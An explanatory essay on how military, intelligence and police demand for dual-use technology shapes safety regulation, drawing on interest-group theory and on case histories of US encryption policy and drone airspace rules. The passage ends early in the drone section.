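# How national security demand for AI limits domestic safety regulation

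## Interest groups, security agencies and safety rules: the background

Armies, intelligence services, border forces and police want artificial intelligence (AI), and they sometimes want to influence who else may have it. Here, "security agencies" means these bodies, and "security demand" means their wish to buy, use or control a technology. Safety regulation is the set of binding rules by which a country tries to prevent harm from a technology at home, such as tests before release, incident reports, limits on use and safeguards for people's rights. The same governments are responsible for both security agencies and safety regulation. Much of AI is dual use, meaning that the same model or camera can serve a shop or a military headquarters, so a rule for the civilian market often applies to a product that a security agency wants to buy.

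Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about who wins when a few large interests face many small ones. Most of that work concerns oil, trucks, banks and drugs, but it leads to fairly definite predictions, some of them conflicting, about what happens to a safety rule when a security agency takes an interest in it.

### The state as customer and as regulator

A government wants the technology it buys to be capable and to arrive soon, from suppliers who will do as they are asked. As a regulator of the same technology, it wants to know what can go wrong and who would suffer, and it may accept delay or a less capable product to find out. These roles conflict most directly when a rule limits what the purchasing agency may do, as a ban on police face recognition would. The conflict is less visible when officials hesitate to press a firm on safety because another department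 depends on its products.

A government's interests as a buyer and as a regulator can also align. No army wants a system that fails in the field, and a large customer can require tests by contract that no law requires. This depends largely on the agency. Police forces use surveillance tools on the people whom domestic rules protect. An intelligence service may even prefer that a flaw in a product go unfixed so that it can exploit it.

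Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, traced how the United States handled this double role with autonomous weapons from the 1990s to the early 2020s. They assume that a state cannot fully benefit from private expertise and fully control the private experts at once. Fast technical change favours leaving firms free, while strong rivalry with another power favours control. When both pressures are moderate, the theory predicts that state and industry will collaborate. When only the pressure from technical change is strong, it predicts voluntary codes and flexible contracts, and when only rivalry is strong, it predicts that the state will try to build its own capacity. When both are strong, it predicts hard regulation, meaning binding duties with monitoring and sanctions. Johansen and Kruck place the United States in this last category from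 the early 2020s.

That contradicts the assumption that a state in an arms race will leave its industry alone. But "control" in this theory means having reliable access to the technology and denying it to rivals, so a country could have a great deal of hard regulation in that sense without protecting its own public from unsafe products. The evidence is also thin, consisting of four periods in one country matched to four predictions. One match looks doubtful. Johansen and Kruck treat the mid-to-late 2010s as a time of moderate technical change, largely because patents levelled off, yet researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

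### Why the smaller interest can win

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, disputed the common assumption that people who share an interest will act together to further it. A tariff, a clean river or a safety law benefits everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to obtain it. In a large group, each member's effort makes no noticeable difference, and each member enjoys whatever the others achieve. A rational, self-interested person therefore leaves the work to others, and too little gets done, which is known as the free-rider problem. Olson argued that large groups can overcome it mainly through coercion or "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties applied to individuals according to whether they contribute.

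In a small group, by contrast, a member who stands to gain enough from a common benefit will pay for at least some of it alone, whatever the others do. An industry of a few firms is often in this position, unlike consumers, taxpayers and the "multitudes with an interest in peace", whom Olson put on the same list.

Suppose a safety rule is worth $2 to each of 300 million people and would cost each of three firms $200 million, so its total benefit and total cost are both $600 million. Suppose also that a $5 million lobbying campaign can raise or lower the rule's chance of adoption by ten percentage points, depending on which side pays for it.

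For one firm, that shift is worth a tenth of $200 million, or $20 million. Any of the three would pay for the whole campaign alone and come out $15 million ahead. For one citizen, it is worth 20 cents. If all 300 million citizens shared the bill, they would pay less than 2 cents each. But each gets the 20 cents whether or not they pay, and no single contribution decides whether the campaign takes place.

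If the rule instead cost each firm $100 million, its $600 million benefit would clearly exceed its $300 million total cost. The firms would still lobby against it, because a tenth of $100 million is twice the price of the campaign. One firm acting alone would find the campaign worth paying for until its own stake fell to $50 million. The three firms together would then stand to lose $150 million, a quarter of what the public stands to gain. The side with less at stake in total can win because the incentive to lobby depends on how much each member stands to gain or lose.

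In *How Bright are the Northern Lights?*, Olson made a similar point with an example of three equal firms. Each gets about a third of any favour the industry obtains, which is usually reason enough to act. He added that most citizens have little reason even to learn about the matter. In a country of a million people, someone who studies public affairs does all the work of studying but receives a millionth of the gain from better policy. Olson called the result "rational ignorance".

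In Olson's theory, a single industry has disproportionate power on questions of special importance to itself, but business as a whole does not always win. It is a large group and has the usual difficulty organising, and on questions that divide a nation it faces other organised interests.

Oliver and Marwell went further in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), arguing that Olson's claim about size holds only where the cost of the benefit grows with the number of people who share it. Lobbying for a law costs much the same whether the law helps a thousand people or a hundred million, and a larger group is more likely to contain someone able and willing to pay. If one person in a hundred would pay, a group of ten has about a 10 per cent chance of including one, a group of a hundred has about a 60 per cent chance, and a group of a thousand is almost certain to include one.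 In the invented example, the rule is worth $2 to everyone. In a real public its value varies, and 300 million people may well include a foundation or a rich campaigner willing to pay the $5 million. Size stops helping only when the campaign costs more than anyone in the group would pay. Diffuse interests therefore start at a disadvantage but are not certain to lose.

Taxation has already solved a security agency's free-rider problem. Olson observed that no major state in modern history has survived on voluntary contributions, however patriotic its citizens, because defence and policing protect people whether or not they pay. A tax-funded agency has staff, lawyers and regular access to ministers and legislators, and it need not recruit members before it objects to a rule. If the rule in the example would delay a system the agency wants, objecting costs the agency almost nothing, and the people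 who would have gained $2 each fund the objection through their taxes. With the agency as an ally, the three firms' side can argue about soldiers' lives as well as costs.

By this reasoning, the agency could support or oppose a safety rule. If it fears unreliable products more than delay, it will support the rule. The agency also differs from a firm, which has a narrow interest, because defence benefits the whole population. The contest may therefore be between two widely shared interests, defence and safety, with a permanent organisation representing only defence.

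### Who gets the rule, and who gets the exemption

Following Olson's work on who organises, Stigler asked in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) what organised groups then obtain. He answered that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" for its own benefit. Industries want money from the state, but they have a stronger interest in having it keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes and fix prices. An industry can supply the votes and resources that political parties need, while voters who lose only a little on each measure do not find it worth fighting. Later writers call the steering of regulation towards an organised group "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase.

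One of Stigler's examples concerns national security. US limits on oil imports cost consumers some $5 billion a year or more, and the government defended them as a way to secure domestic supplies in case of war. Stigler did not dispute that a country might want such supplies, but he questioned whether quotas were a sensible way to get them. A tariff would also have restricted imports, and the Treasury would have kept the proceeds. Quotas gave that gain to refiners instead. They also suited refiners better than a cash subsidy, which refiners would have had to share with every newcomer to the business. Analysts can examine any rule that officials justify by security in the same way, by asking whether a cheaper means to the same end was available and, if so, who gained from its rejection.

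Stigler's statistical evidence is weaker than his prose suggests. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, ostensibly to protect roads. Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks and where railways carried goods over longer distances, because trucks competed less on long routes. Both results are consistent with organised interests shaping the rules. But limits were also looser where the roads were better, which is what a conscientious regulator would have chosen. A second test, on occupational licensing, gave results that Stigler himself described as not robust. An anniversary essay at ProMarket recommends Stigler's article but lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses.

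The economist Sam Peltzman holds a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A safety rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms, because they can bear the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones. The examples are drug approval and the American banking reforms of 2010. On this view, a large AI developer might welcome some safety rules, and its support would not show whether the rules were good or bad.

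The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture theory too simple. According to *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's book on regulatory politics, he compared a single explanation of such politics to a single explanation of disease. Wilson sorted policies by who benefits and who bears the burden. The examples in the last column of the table are illustrative.

| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's term | A possible case in AI |
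|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spread | Widely spread | Majoritarian politics | Public testing paid for by general taxation |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group politics | A purchasing rule that favours one set of suppliers over another |
| Concentrated | Widely spread | Client politics | An exemption for one agency and its suppliers |
| Widely spread | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Compulsory tests that a few developers pay for |

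A single bill can fall into two of Wilson's categories. The duty to test a powerful model is entrepreneurial politics, because a legislator or campaigner has to rally people who would each gain a little against firms that would each lose a lot. Exempting security agencies from that duty is client politics, because a few gain and hardly anyone notices the loss. If Wilson was right, it should be much easier to win an exemption than to defeat a whole law, and exemptions should appear even in laws passed despite the industry's objections.

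*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, Cameron's teaching text at Princeton, keeps Wilson's four names but sorts policies by which side has an effective organisation, because politics partly determines how costs and benefits are spread. This version suits security agencies better, because their strength comes from being organised and depends little on the money they stand to gain or lose. Cameron also stresses that officials have their own aims, and that politicians will sometimes heed an unorganised public if they expect it to vote against them at the next election. A harder objection to Wilson, which DeLong takes from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, is that often no one knows who will bear the costs or receive the benefits. This is especially true of the most capable AI models.

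Wilson saw regulators as more defensive than greedy for power, and he gave weight to what they fear. An official at the American drug agency fears approving a harmful drug more than delaying one that might have saved patients. By the same reasoning, a military official should worry more about a rival having a weapon that his own side lacks than about a product on general sale harming civilians at home. Such an official could resist a safety rule in good faith, even if no firm had captured any officials.

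### Timing and the language of threat

With a new technology, the balance between the two sides shifts during the debate. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between what policymakers learn and how powerful the industry becomes. Policymakers cannot write the best rule at first because much of the harm becomes visible only once people use the technology. But use also makes the industry grow and gain political power, which Callander traces to four sources: how many voters work in the firms and their supply chains, where those voters are located within the electoral system, public sympathy, and money. By the time policymakers know what to do, the industry may be able to stop them. Early entrants may also lobby for standards that favour their own designs and shut out better ones.

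Callander suggests two ways a legislature could improve the odds of effective regulation. It could decide early which agency has authority over AI, preferably a new one with some insulation from political pressure. Or it could separate the sources of political power, so that the richest firms are not also the largest employers and the most popular with the public. The chapter is a short sketch and offers little evidence beyond the example of the cryptocurrency industry, the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

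Callander's race does not include security demand, but such demand would affect both the industry and policymakers. The industry would move faster because military contracts help it grow and it can win sympathy by saying it serves national defence. But an agency that tests systems before buying them may learn of their faults sooner than a legislator who waits for accidents, which would give policymakers more time if the agency shares its findings rather than classifying them.

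All these accounts treat the interests of each side as more or less given. By contrast, the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, argued in the 1990s that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone succeeds in presenting it as one. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains this as a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise does. According to another article at E-International Relations, a speaker first presents something as a threat to the survival of a "referent object", such as the state. Leaders can take the issue out of normal politics and adopt emergency measures only if an audience accepts the claim. The School generally regarded treating an issue this way as a failure of ordinary politics, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) also stresses the danger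 of extreme responses beyond legal and political control.

How far securitisation theory applies depends on what counts as an emergency measure. Floyd distinguishes exceptional measures from those possible under existing, non-emergency law. An order that suspends the usual procedure overnight is exceptional. An exemption that passes through committee, debate and a vote is harder to call exceptional, even if every speaker mentioned national survival. So the theory in its strict form fits sudden executive action better than provisions written into statutes.

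Stigler and the Copenhagen School disagree most sharply about what talk of security achieves. Stigler treats it as a respectable cover for a benefit that an industry wanted anyway, which works best when few people are paying attention. The Copenhagen School argues that it changes what an audience will tolerate, so it cannot work without one. A captured rule is therefore likely to contain a little-discussed clause drafted with the help of those who gain from it, while a securitised rule should come with public alarm and a departure from normal procedure. Johansen and Kruck add a third possibility, in which rivalry and rapid change lead the state to bind its suppliers more tightly than they would like. Callander's race implies that rules adopted while an industry is young should be stronger than those adopted after it has grown.

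### Five effects and four rival explanations

Security demand can affect a safety rule in at least five ways.

- Exemption: a clause places security agencies, or uses for security purposes, outside the law.
- Dilution: the rule survives with weaker duties, later deadlines or smaller penalties.
- Blocking: the rule fails to pass or never takes effect.
- Redirection: the rule comes to aim at threats that security agencies care about, such as foreign suppliers or theft, in place of harm to the public.
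- Strengthening: security agencies bring about tests, reports or limits that protect the public as well.

More than one of these can occur in a single law, and judging them requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise. For example, a law may have needed an exemption for the army in order to pass. If so, it protects more people with the exemption than it would have if it had failed.

Other causes, most obviously ordinary industry lobbying, are also easily mistaken for security demand. Firms opposed costly rules long before any army wanted their products, and a firm may cite national defence only because it is the most persuasive argument available. To distinguish lobbying from security demand, researchers can check whether security agencies themselves asked for the change and whether similar rules also failed in fields where those agencies had no interest.

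Ideology can also lead legislators to oppose AI safety rules. Drawing on both Olson and Stigler, Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general law on injury, contract and crime can already deal with AI, and that rules written for one technology tend to entrench large firms and go out of date. A legislator persuaded by this argument will vote against an AI safety bill without considering the armed forces. The theory of capture can therefore help explain why a safety rule is missing, but it can also be a reason to oppose one.

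Legislative deadlock can also explain why AI bills fail. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 federal bills on AI in one two-year Congress, and most bills on any subject fail, so the failure of one is weak evidence that anyone in particular blocked it. The evidence that security demand was responsible is stronger when a bill was advancing and stopped after an agency objected, or when the provisions an agency wanted passed and the rest did not.

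The last rival explanation is that the security need was real and the rule was a reasonable response to it. Publishing test results, for instance, can help an enemy. Stigler's treatment of the oil quotas provides a way to check this explanation. A measure that meets a real need should be about as narrow as that need. If a separate confidential procedure would have protected the secrets, a complete exemption needs another explanation.

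The cases run from encryption in the 1970s to American controls on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, in 2026. They differ in country, technology and the agencies involved, so a comparison needs the same five questions each time:

1. What protection did people seek?
2. What did the security agencies want?
3. Who was organised on each side?
4. What rule resulted?
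5. Does something other than security demand explain the result?

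## Encryption in the United States since the 1970s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks rely on it for transfers, hospitals for records, and nearly everyone for messages and web pages. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects the U.S. government's communications and also intercepts and deciphers those of foreigners, two jobs that conflict on encryption policy. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) joined the policy debate in the early 1990s because it feared that wiretaps would stop working.

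People wanted the protection of encryption strong enough to resist any eavesdropper, in products that anyone could buy. No safety law dealt with this. The main rules were export licences and federal technical standards. The standards bind only government bodies, but most manufacturers follow them because the government buys so much. *Privacy on the Line* (Diffie and Landau, 2007) gives a detailed history of the dispute, but it is not neutral, since Diffie helped to invent modern cryptography and was an early critic of the government's policy.

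### The 56-bit key

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An eavesdropper who knows of no flaw in the encryption method has to try keys one by one, and on average finds the right one after trying half of them.

| Key length | Where it appeared | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Software with quick export approval, early 1990s | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
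| 56 bits | Data Encryption Standard, 1977 | 72 thousand trillion | 2.3 years |
| 80 bits | Clipper chip, 1993 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 128 bits | Shortest key of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 2001 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

In 1973 and again in 1974, the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, asked for cipher designs to protect unclassified government data. It chose one from IBM, with advice from the NSA, and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Outside cryptographers objected that its 56-bit key was too short, and some suspected the NSA of planting a secret weakness in it.

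The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's staff report *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but had not tampered with the design. Thomas Johnson wrote more bluntly, in an internal NSA history that the agency later declassified in part, that the NSA had pressed for 48 bits instead of 64 before the two sides compromised on 56. At a billion guesses a second, trying every 48-bit key would take a little over three days, while trying every 64-bit key would take 585 years.

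The suspicion of a planted weakness appears to have been wrong. IBM had declined to explain some of its design choices because the NSA asked it not to. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, revealed that those choices hardened DES against a method of attack that academic researchers did not publish until around 1990. A former NSA evaluator recalled in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that American banks and the government would be using the cipher, so "it had to be as good as advertised". That explanation fits the internal design but not the key length. The NSA's request for a shorter key makes more sense if it wanted a cipher that only a very rich attacker could break than if it simply wanted the strongest one.

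Experts disagreed about how much money an attacker would need to break DES. At a government workshop in 1976, most participants thought a machine to search all the keys would cost $10 million to $12 million and take six months to ten years to finish. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could finish in a day. Most of the scientists consulted by Senate staff considered DES adequate for at least five to ten years. That was a reasonable estimate, but the standard lasted far longer. It became the world's most widely used cipher, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, and American financial firms depended on it almost entirely.

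In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used a purpose-built $250,000 machine to find a DES key in 56 hours, after trying a quarter of the possible keys. That is nearly 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

### The standards agency wins a law and loses the budget

The NSA once had a near monopoly on cryptography, and it tried to keep some control as civilian research grew. In 1979 its director threatened to seek laws limiting what researchers could publish, then settled for voluntary review. In 1982 the agency persuaded the Bureau of Standards to shelve plans for a standard in public-key cryptography, a then new technique that lets two people who have never met set up a secret key.

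A 1984 presidential directive extended federal security policy to "sensitive, but unclassified" information, and a follow-up put a Defense Department team in charge. Officials from several security agencies then visited Mead Data Central, a company that sold access to news and legal databases, to ask who used its service and whether it would accept monitoring. Around the same time, the NSA told banks that it would stop supporting DES and offered them secret hardware instead. The banks had recently spent heavily on DES at the government's urging, and they needed encryption that worked abroad.

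Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987. The act gave responsibility for civilian standards to the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had to consult the NSA but did not have to obey it. The NSA later complained in an internal memo that the bill's sponsor had arranged for a unanimous voice vote before the agency understood the bill.

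NIST had little staff or money for the job. Its computer security operation had 16 employees and $1.1 million in 1987, while the NSA's unclassified program alone had 300 employees and $40 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the new duties would cost $4 million to $5 million a year, but NIST's budget for the work was only $1.9 million in 1990. In 1989 NIST's acting director signed a memorandum with the NSA under which a joint group, with three members from each agency, would review proposed standards before the public saw them. Defense Department officials could appeal to the Secretary of Defense.

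According to Diffie and Landau, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment thought the memorandum gave the NSA much more authority than the Act was meant to give it. The acting director replied that the NSA fully understood the law and would implement it.

The law seems to have been diluted after it passed. A tight budget and a White House that preferred defence spending explain part of this, but the NSA itself negotiated the memorandum. Its permanent staff could keep working on the problem after the vote, when legislators and bankers had turned to other business. Olson's theory of organised interests would predict this kind of advantage. Industry lobbying does not explain the dilution, since the banks wanted the NSA kept at a distance.

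### Export licences and the Clipper chip

Americans could buy any encryption at home, but companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad because the department classed encryption as a munition. In the early 1990s the government quickly approved certain software with 40-bit keys but continued to restrict DES. Most large American companies made more than half their sales abroad, and separate home and export versions were expensive, so companies often left out strong encryption. The export rules therefore weakened protection at home, though Congress had never voted for that. The government later applied export controls to AI models as well.

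In 1992 AT&T announced a $1,295 device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA designed an alternative, AT&T agreed to use it, and in April 1993 the Clinton administration announced it as the Clipper chip. The chip offered strong encryption that companies could export, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement called "key escrow".

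1. Each chip received its own permanent key at the factory. Two federal agencies each held half of a copy, and neither half was any use alone.
2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh key for that call.
3. The sending chip also transmitted a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number and the key for the call, which the chip had encrypted with its permanent key. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid block.
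4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap recorded the call and the block, read the serial number, and asked the two agencies for their halves of the permanent key. With both halves they could recover the key for the call and listen.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, obtained a related device from the NSA and asked whether someone could use the strong cipher while denying the police access. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that he found in 1994 that the safeguard against this was weak. A modified device could send a false access block that an ordinary Clipper device would accept but investigators could not use.

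NIST (1994) replied that key escrow still met its basic aim and was voluntary. A criminal could have evaded Clipper more easily by buying another product. One of the main objections from the start had been that the system would work best against people who made no effort to avoid it.

### Who opposed Clipper

NIST received 320 letters about the proposed standard. Only Motorola, which made secure telephones, and one computer science professor supported it. Some government agencies had no comment, and everyone else opposed it, including several other agencies. NIST adopted the standard anyway in February 1994.

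The opponents had different things to lose. The American Civil Liberties Union was defending private conversation, which suffers when people know the state can listen, even if it seldom does. Bankers at Citicorp also objected, and banks needed a system that foreign counterparts would trust. Computer companies stood to lose control over their products, because they would need government permission to buy a secret chip from an approved supplier. They would also have to sell it to foreign customers who knew that Washington held the keys. Cryptographers could not examine the classified cipher. The public probably had the largest stake in total, but each person's share was small.

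Lack of customers stopped the standard, which had gone ahead despite about 300 hostile letters. By the autumn of 1995, AT&T had sold roughly 17,000 of its telephone devices in all versions. The FBI had bought 9,000 of them, with Clipper chips, to start the market, and most of the others were an export model without Clipper.

After the administration failed to create demand for escrow, it made escrow a condition of export. From January 1997, companies could sell 56-bit products abroad for two years if they promised to develop key recovery systems.

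Export restrictions on encryption gave a small number of rich companies a direct reason to fight. A software company could estimate the sales it was losing, some of them to German competitors that faced no such restriction. Because the exporters wanted to sell one product everywhere, their victory also brought strong encryption to people at home who had never written to NIST. This suggests that the public would have done worse if foreign and domestic customers had bought different products.

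### Why the export rules fell

The exporters won looser controls only after a struggle in Congress. In 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, asked Congress to limit encryption inside the United States. The House National Security Committee then took a bill that would have relaxed export controls and rewrote it to tighten them and restrict domestic use as well. Two years later a new version of the original bill passed all five committees with jurisdiction. In September 1999, before it reached a floor vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. From January 2000, key length no longer mattered much when exporting ordinary commercial products, while sales to foreign governments and customised equipment remained under tighter control.

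Pressure from exporters explains much of this, but not why the government held out until 1999. Several other things had changed by then. In the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a panel of 16 experts had called for a policy that promoted wide use of encryption. Thirteen had security clearances and one was a former deputy director of the NSA, so the administration could not easily dismiss them as naive. The panel also concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without classified information. It accepted that wider use would make police work harder and recommended more resources to help the police adapt.

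European governments loosened their own rules after reports that an American-led surveillance network was intercepting commercial traffic. The US administration had also failed to persuade the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of industrialised democracies, to support key escrow.

The courts also threatened the licensing rules. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him that he would need a licence. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit majority held that the rules violated the constitutional protection of free speech because they gave officials unlimited discretion, set no deadline once an application reached the president, and did not let rejected applicants go to court. The judges later withdrew the opinion so that the case could be reheard, but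 the rehearing never happened because the new rules gave the government grounds to argue that the case was moot. The opinion therefore left no binding precedent, though in the autumn of 1999 the government had reason to fear that the case would produce one.

The armed forces also needed the change. They were trying to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and export controls discouraged companies from putting good encryption in it. Diffie and Landau regard this as an important practical problem for the government. If they are right, by 1999 security demand both supported and weakened the controls, which the NSA and FBI had defended but which hurt the military as a customer.

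By the early 2000s, security agencies had come to want strong public encryption for their own use. To replace DES, NIST ran an open international competition, chose a Belgian design in 2000 and adopted it the next year as the Advanced Encryption Standard. In 2003 the government approved it for classified information at every level, with longer keys required for top secret material.

### What the weakened standards cost later

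Much of the software written under the export rules could use either strong or weaker "export-grade" encryption, and the export-grade option often remained after 2000. In 2015 two research teams showed how attackers could exploit it on the web. Both studies concerned public-key methods, which the export rules had limited to 512-bit keys. These methods need much longer keys than DES because there are faster ways to break them than trying every key.

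In *A Messy State of the Union* (2015), Beurdouche and colleagues tested web software by sending it messages in orders that the protocol forbids. Some widely used programs accepted an export-grade key they had not requested. An attacker on the network could therefore force a connection to use a key that could be broken with about $100 of rented computing. When the researchers disclosed the flaw, known as FREAK, scans by a University of Michigan team found that about 26 per cent of all servers offering secure web pages supported export-grade keys, as did about 37 per cent of those with certificates that browsers trust.

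*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015), known as the Logjam study, examined another way of agreeing on keys. The researchers scanned secure sites among the million most popular web domains and found that 8.4 per cent still supported the export-grade version of this method. Most of these sites used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of computation on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute, which exposed roughly 7 per cent of the scanned sites. They also estimated that a state had the resources for the much larger computation needed for a common 1,024-bit prime.

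The export rules did not require anyone to keep a useless option for 15 years, so careless maintenance is partly to blame. But many of the people at risk in 2015 had been children when the rules ended, and nobody had counted them when officials weighed the policy's harms in the 1990s.

Dual_EC_DRBG involved a more deliberate weakness. Encryption software makes keys from unpredictable numbers, and in 2006 NIST published several approved methods of generating them, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose two constants in the NSA's method might know a secret relationship between them. Anyone who knew that secret could use a small sample of output to predict the numbers that followed. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of choosing the constants for this purpose.

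In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to insert weaknesses into encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in one of its standards, and later removed it from the standard. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a widely used product. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

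Anyone who takes control of such a weakness can use it. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) examines firewalls from Juniper Networks that used the same generator. In 2012 an intruder changed one of the constants, which would have let whoever held the matching secret read traffic that customers thought was safe. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that an agency can keep a weakness for its own use. The incident is also relevant to the 1989 arrangement, because the civilian agency had relied on the NSA's expertise and published the result under its own name.

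### The argument over lawful access

Police forces ask companies to keep a way of complying with warrants, but seldom ask for weak encryption as such. They argue that a judge can authorise a search of a home or a car, so a company that builds a system it cannot open in effect puts some evidence beyond any court's reach. A British government spokesperson made this case to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, arguing that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals would benefit and that decisions about public safety should not be made "in the boardrooms of technology companies".

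Intelligence agencies collect much of their information abroad, and any strong encryption product that spreads widely makes that work harder. A State Department official gave this as the reason for export controls in Bernstein's case. A company that answers court orders could satisfy a police force, but it would not help an intelligence service whose target uses a foreign product.

Fifteen computer scientists, including Blaze, Diffie and Landau, replied with mainly practical objections in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson and colleagues, 2015). Well-designed systems now delete the key to each conversation when it ends, so that someone who later steals keys cannot read old messages. Guaranteed access would mean keeping those keys or something equivalent. It would also make systems more complicated and so more prone to flaws. Whoever held the means of access would become an obvious target for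 foreign spies. A company with customers in many countries would have to decide which governments to give access.

None of this proves that safe access is impossible, and the paper calls on governments to propose a specific design that outsiders can test. Much of the risk depends on the design, since a method that requires physical possession of one suspect's phone endangers fewer people than a remote method that works on everyone's messages. The disagreement is over how much added risk to all users is acceptable in exchange for evidence in some cases, and neither side has good figures for its half of that comparison.

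### Salt Typhoon and the order to Apple

In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers had broken into several of the country's largest telecommunications companies. Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links the group, known as Salt Typhoon, to China's Ministry of State Security. A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that they can be wiretapped. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said in November 2024 that the hackers had copied some information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. A month later the cybersecurity agency advised senior officials to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message.

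The episode supports the warning in *Keys Under Doormats* that systems for police access attract spies, but it does not show that those systems let the hackers in. Telephone networks had many other weaknesses. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the government received a warning about a "perilous" situation well before the intrusions came to light.

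The United States has never required companies to keep keys to all the encryption they sell. Britain comes closer to this under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets the Home Office issue a "technical capability notice" requiring a company to maintain the ability to hand over data. The CADE Project's *Apple challenges UK order on access to encrypted iCloud data* explains that the notice does not itself authorise access to any particular account.

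In January 2025 Apple received a Technical Capability Notice from Britain's Home Office concerning its iCloud storage service. An optional iCloud feature, Advanced Data Protection, keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the data those users store. FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) describes the order as covering Apple's users worldwide. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain that February and did not build a way to access the encrypted data.

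British law forbids companies to reveal such notices, so the public learned of this one through a leak to *The Washington Post*. Clipper's opponents had a published proposal, a comment period and a product they could refuse to buy, whereas Apple's British customers could not even get officials to confirm that the order existed. Some of the most powerful objections came from Washington. According to Martin, President Trump compared the order to Chinese practice, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, spoke of "grave concern".

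Later in 2025 the Home Office issued a second notice, which reportedly covers only customers in Britain. American pressure probably explains the change, though neither notice is public. EFF (2025) argued that the narrower demand was no better.

Apple challenged the second notice in July 2026, according to CyberInsider. On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears surveillance cases, confirmed that Apple had received a notice and rejected the government's argument that saying so would damage national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges said "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it.

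They have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. In late November, Apple's customers elsewhere could still turn on the protection it had withdrawn in Britain.

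## Drones and military aircraft in civilian airspace

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides who may fly over the United States and with what equipment. Military, border enforcement and police aircraft share airspace with airliners, so a civilian safety rule can directly bind a security agency, which the export controls on encryption never did.

### The 2012 Act

Before 2012 the FAA approved government drones one operation at a time and allowed almost no commercial ones. The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of that year set deadlines for opening the airspace to both kinds of drone. Drones took up only six pages of the 300-page law, according to Ravich's *FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012*.

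Congress gave the Secretary of Transportation 270 days to write a plan for bringing civil drones into ordinary airspace, a process the FAA was to complete by September 2015. In a separate section, Congress told the FAA to speed up approvals for public bodies and to let police and fire services start sooner, with drones of up to 4.4 pounds flown in daylight, below 400 feet, within the operator's sight and away from airports.

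The manufacturers' trade body, the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), claimed much of the credit. In slides that journalists published in 2012, it told members that the House had often adopted its suggested wording. Its members included General Atomics, which makes the Predator and the Reaper, and other firms that had grown by supplying the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. As those wars wound down, the firms needed new customers. They had supporters in the Congressional Unmanned Systems Caucus, whose co-chairman, Buck McKeon, also chaired the House Armed Services Committee. Police chiefs wanted drones as a much less expensive alternative to helicopters.

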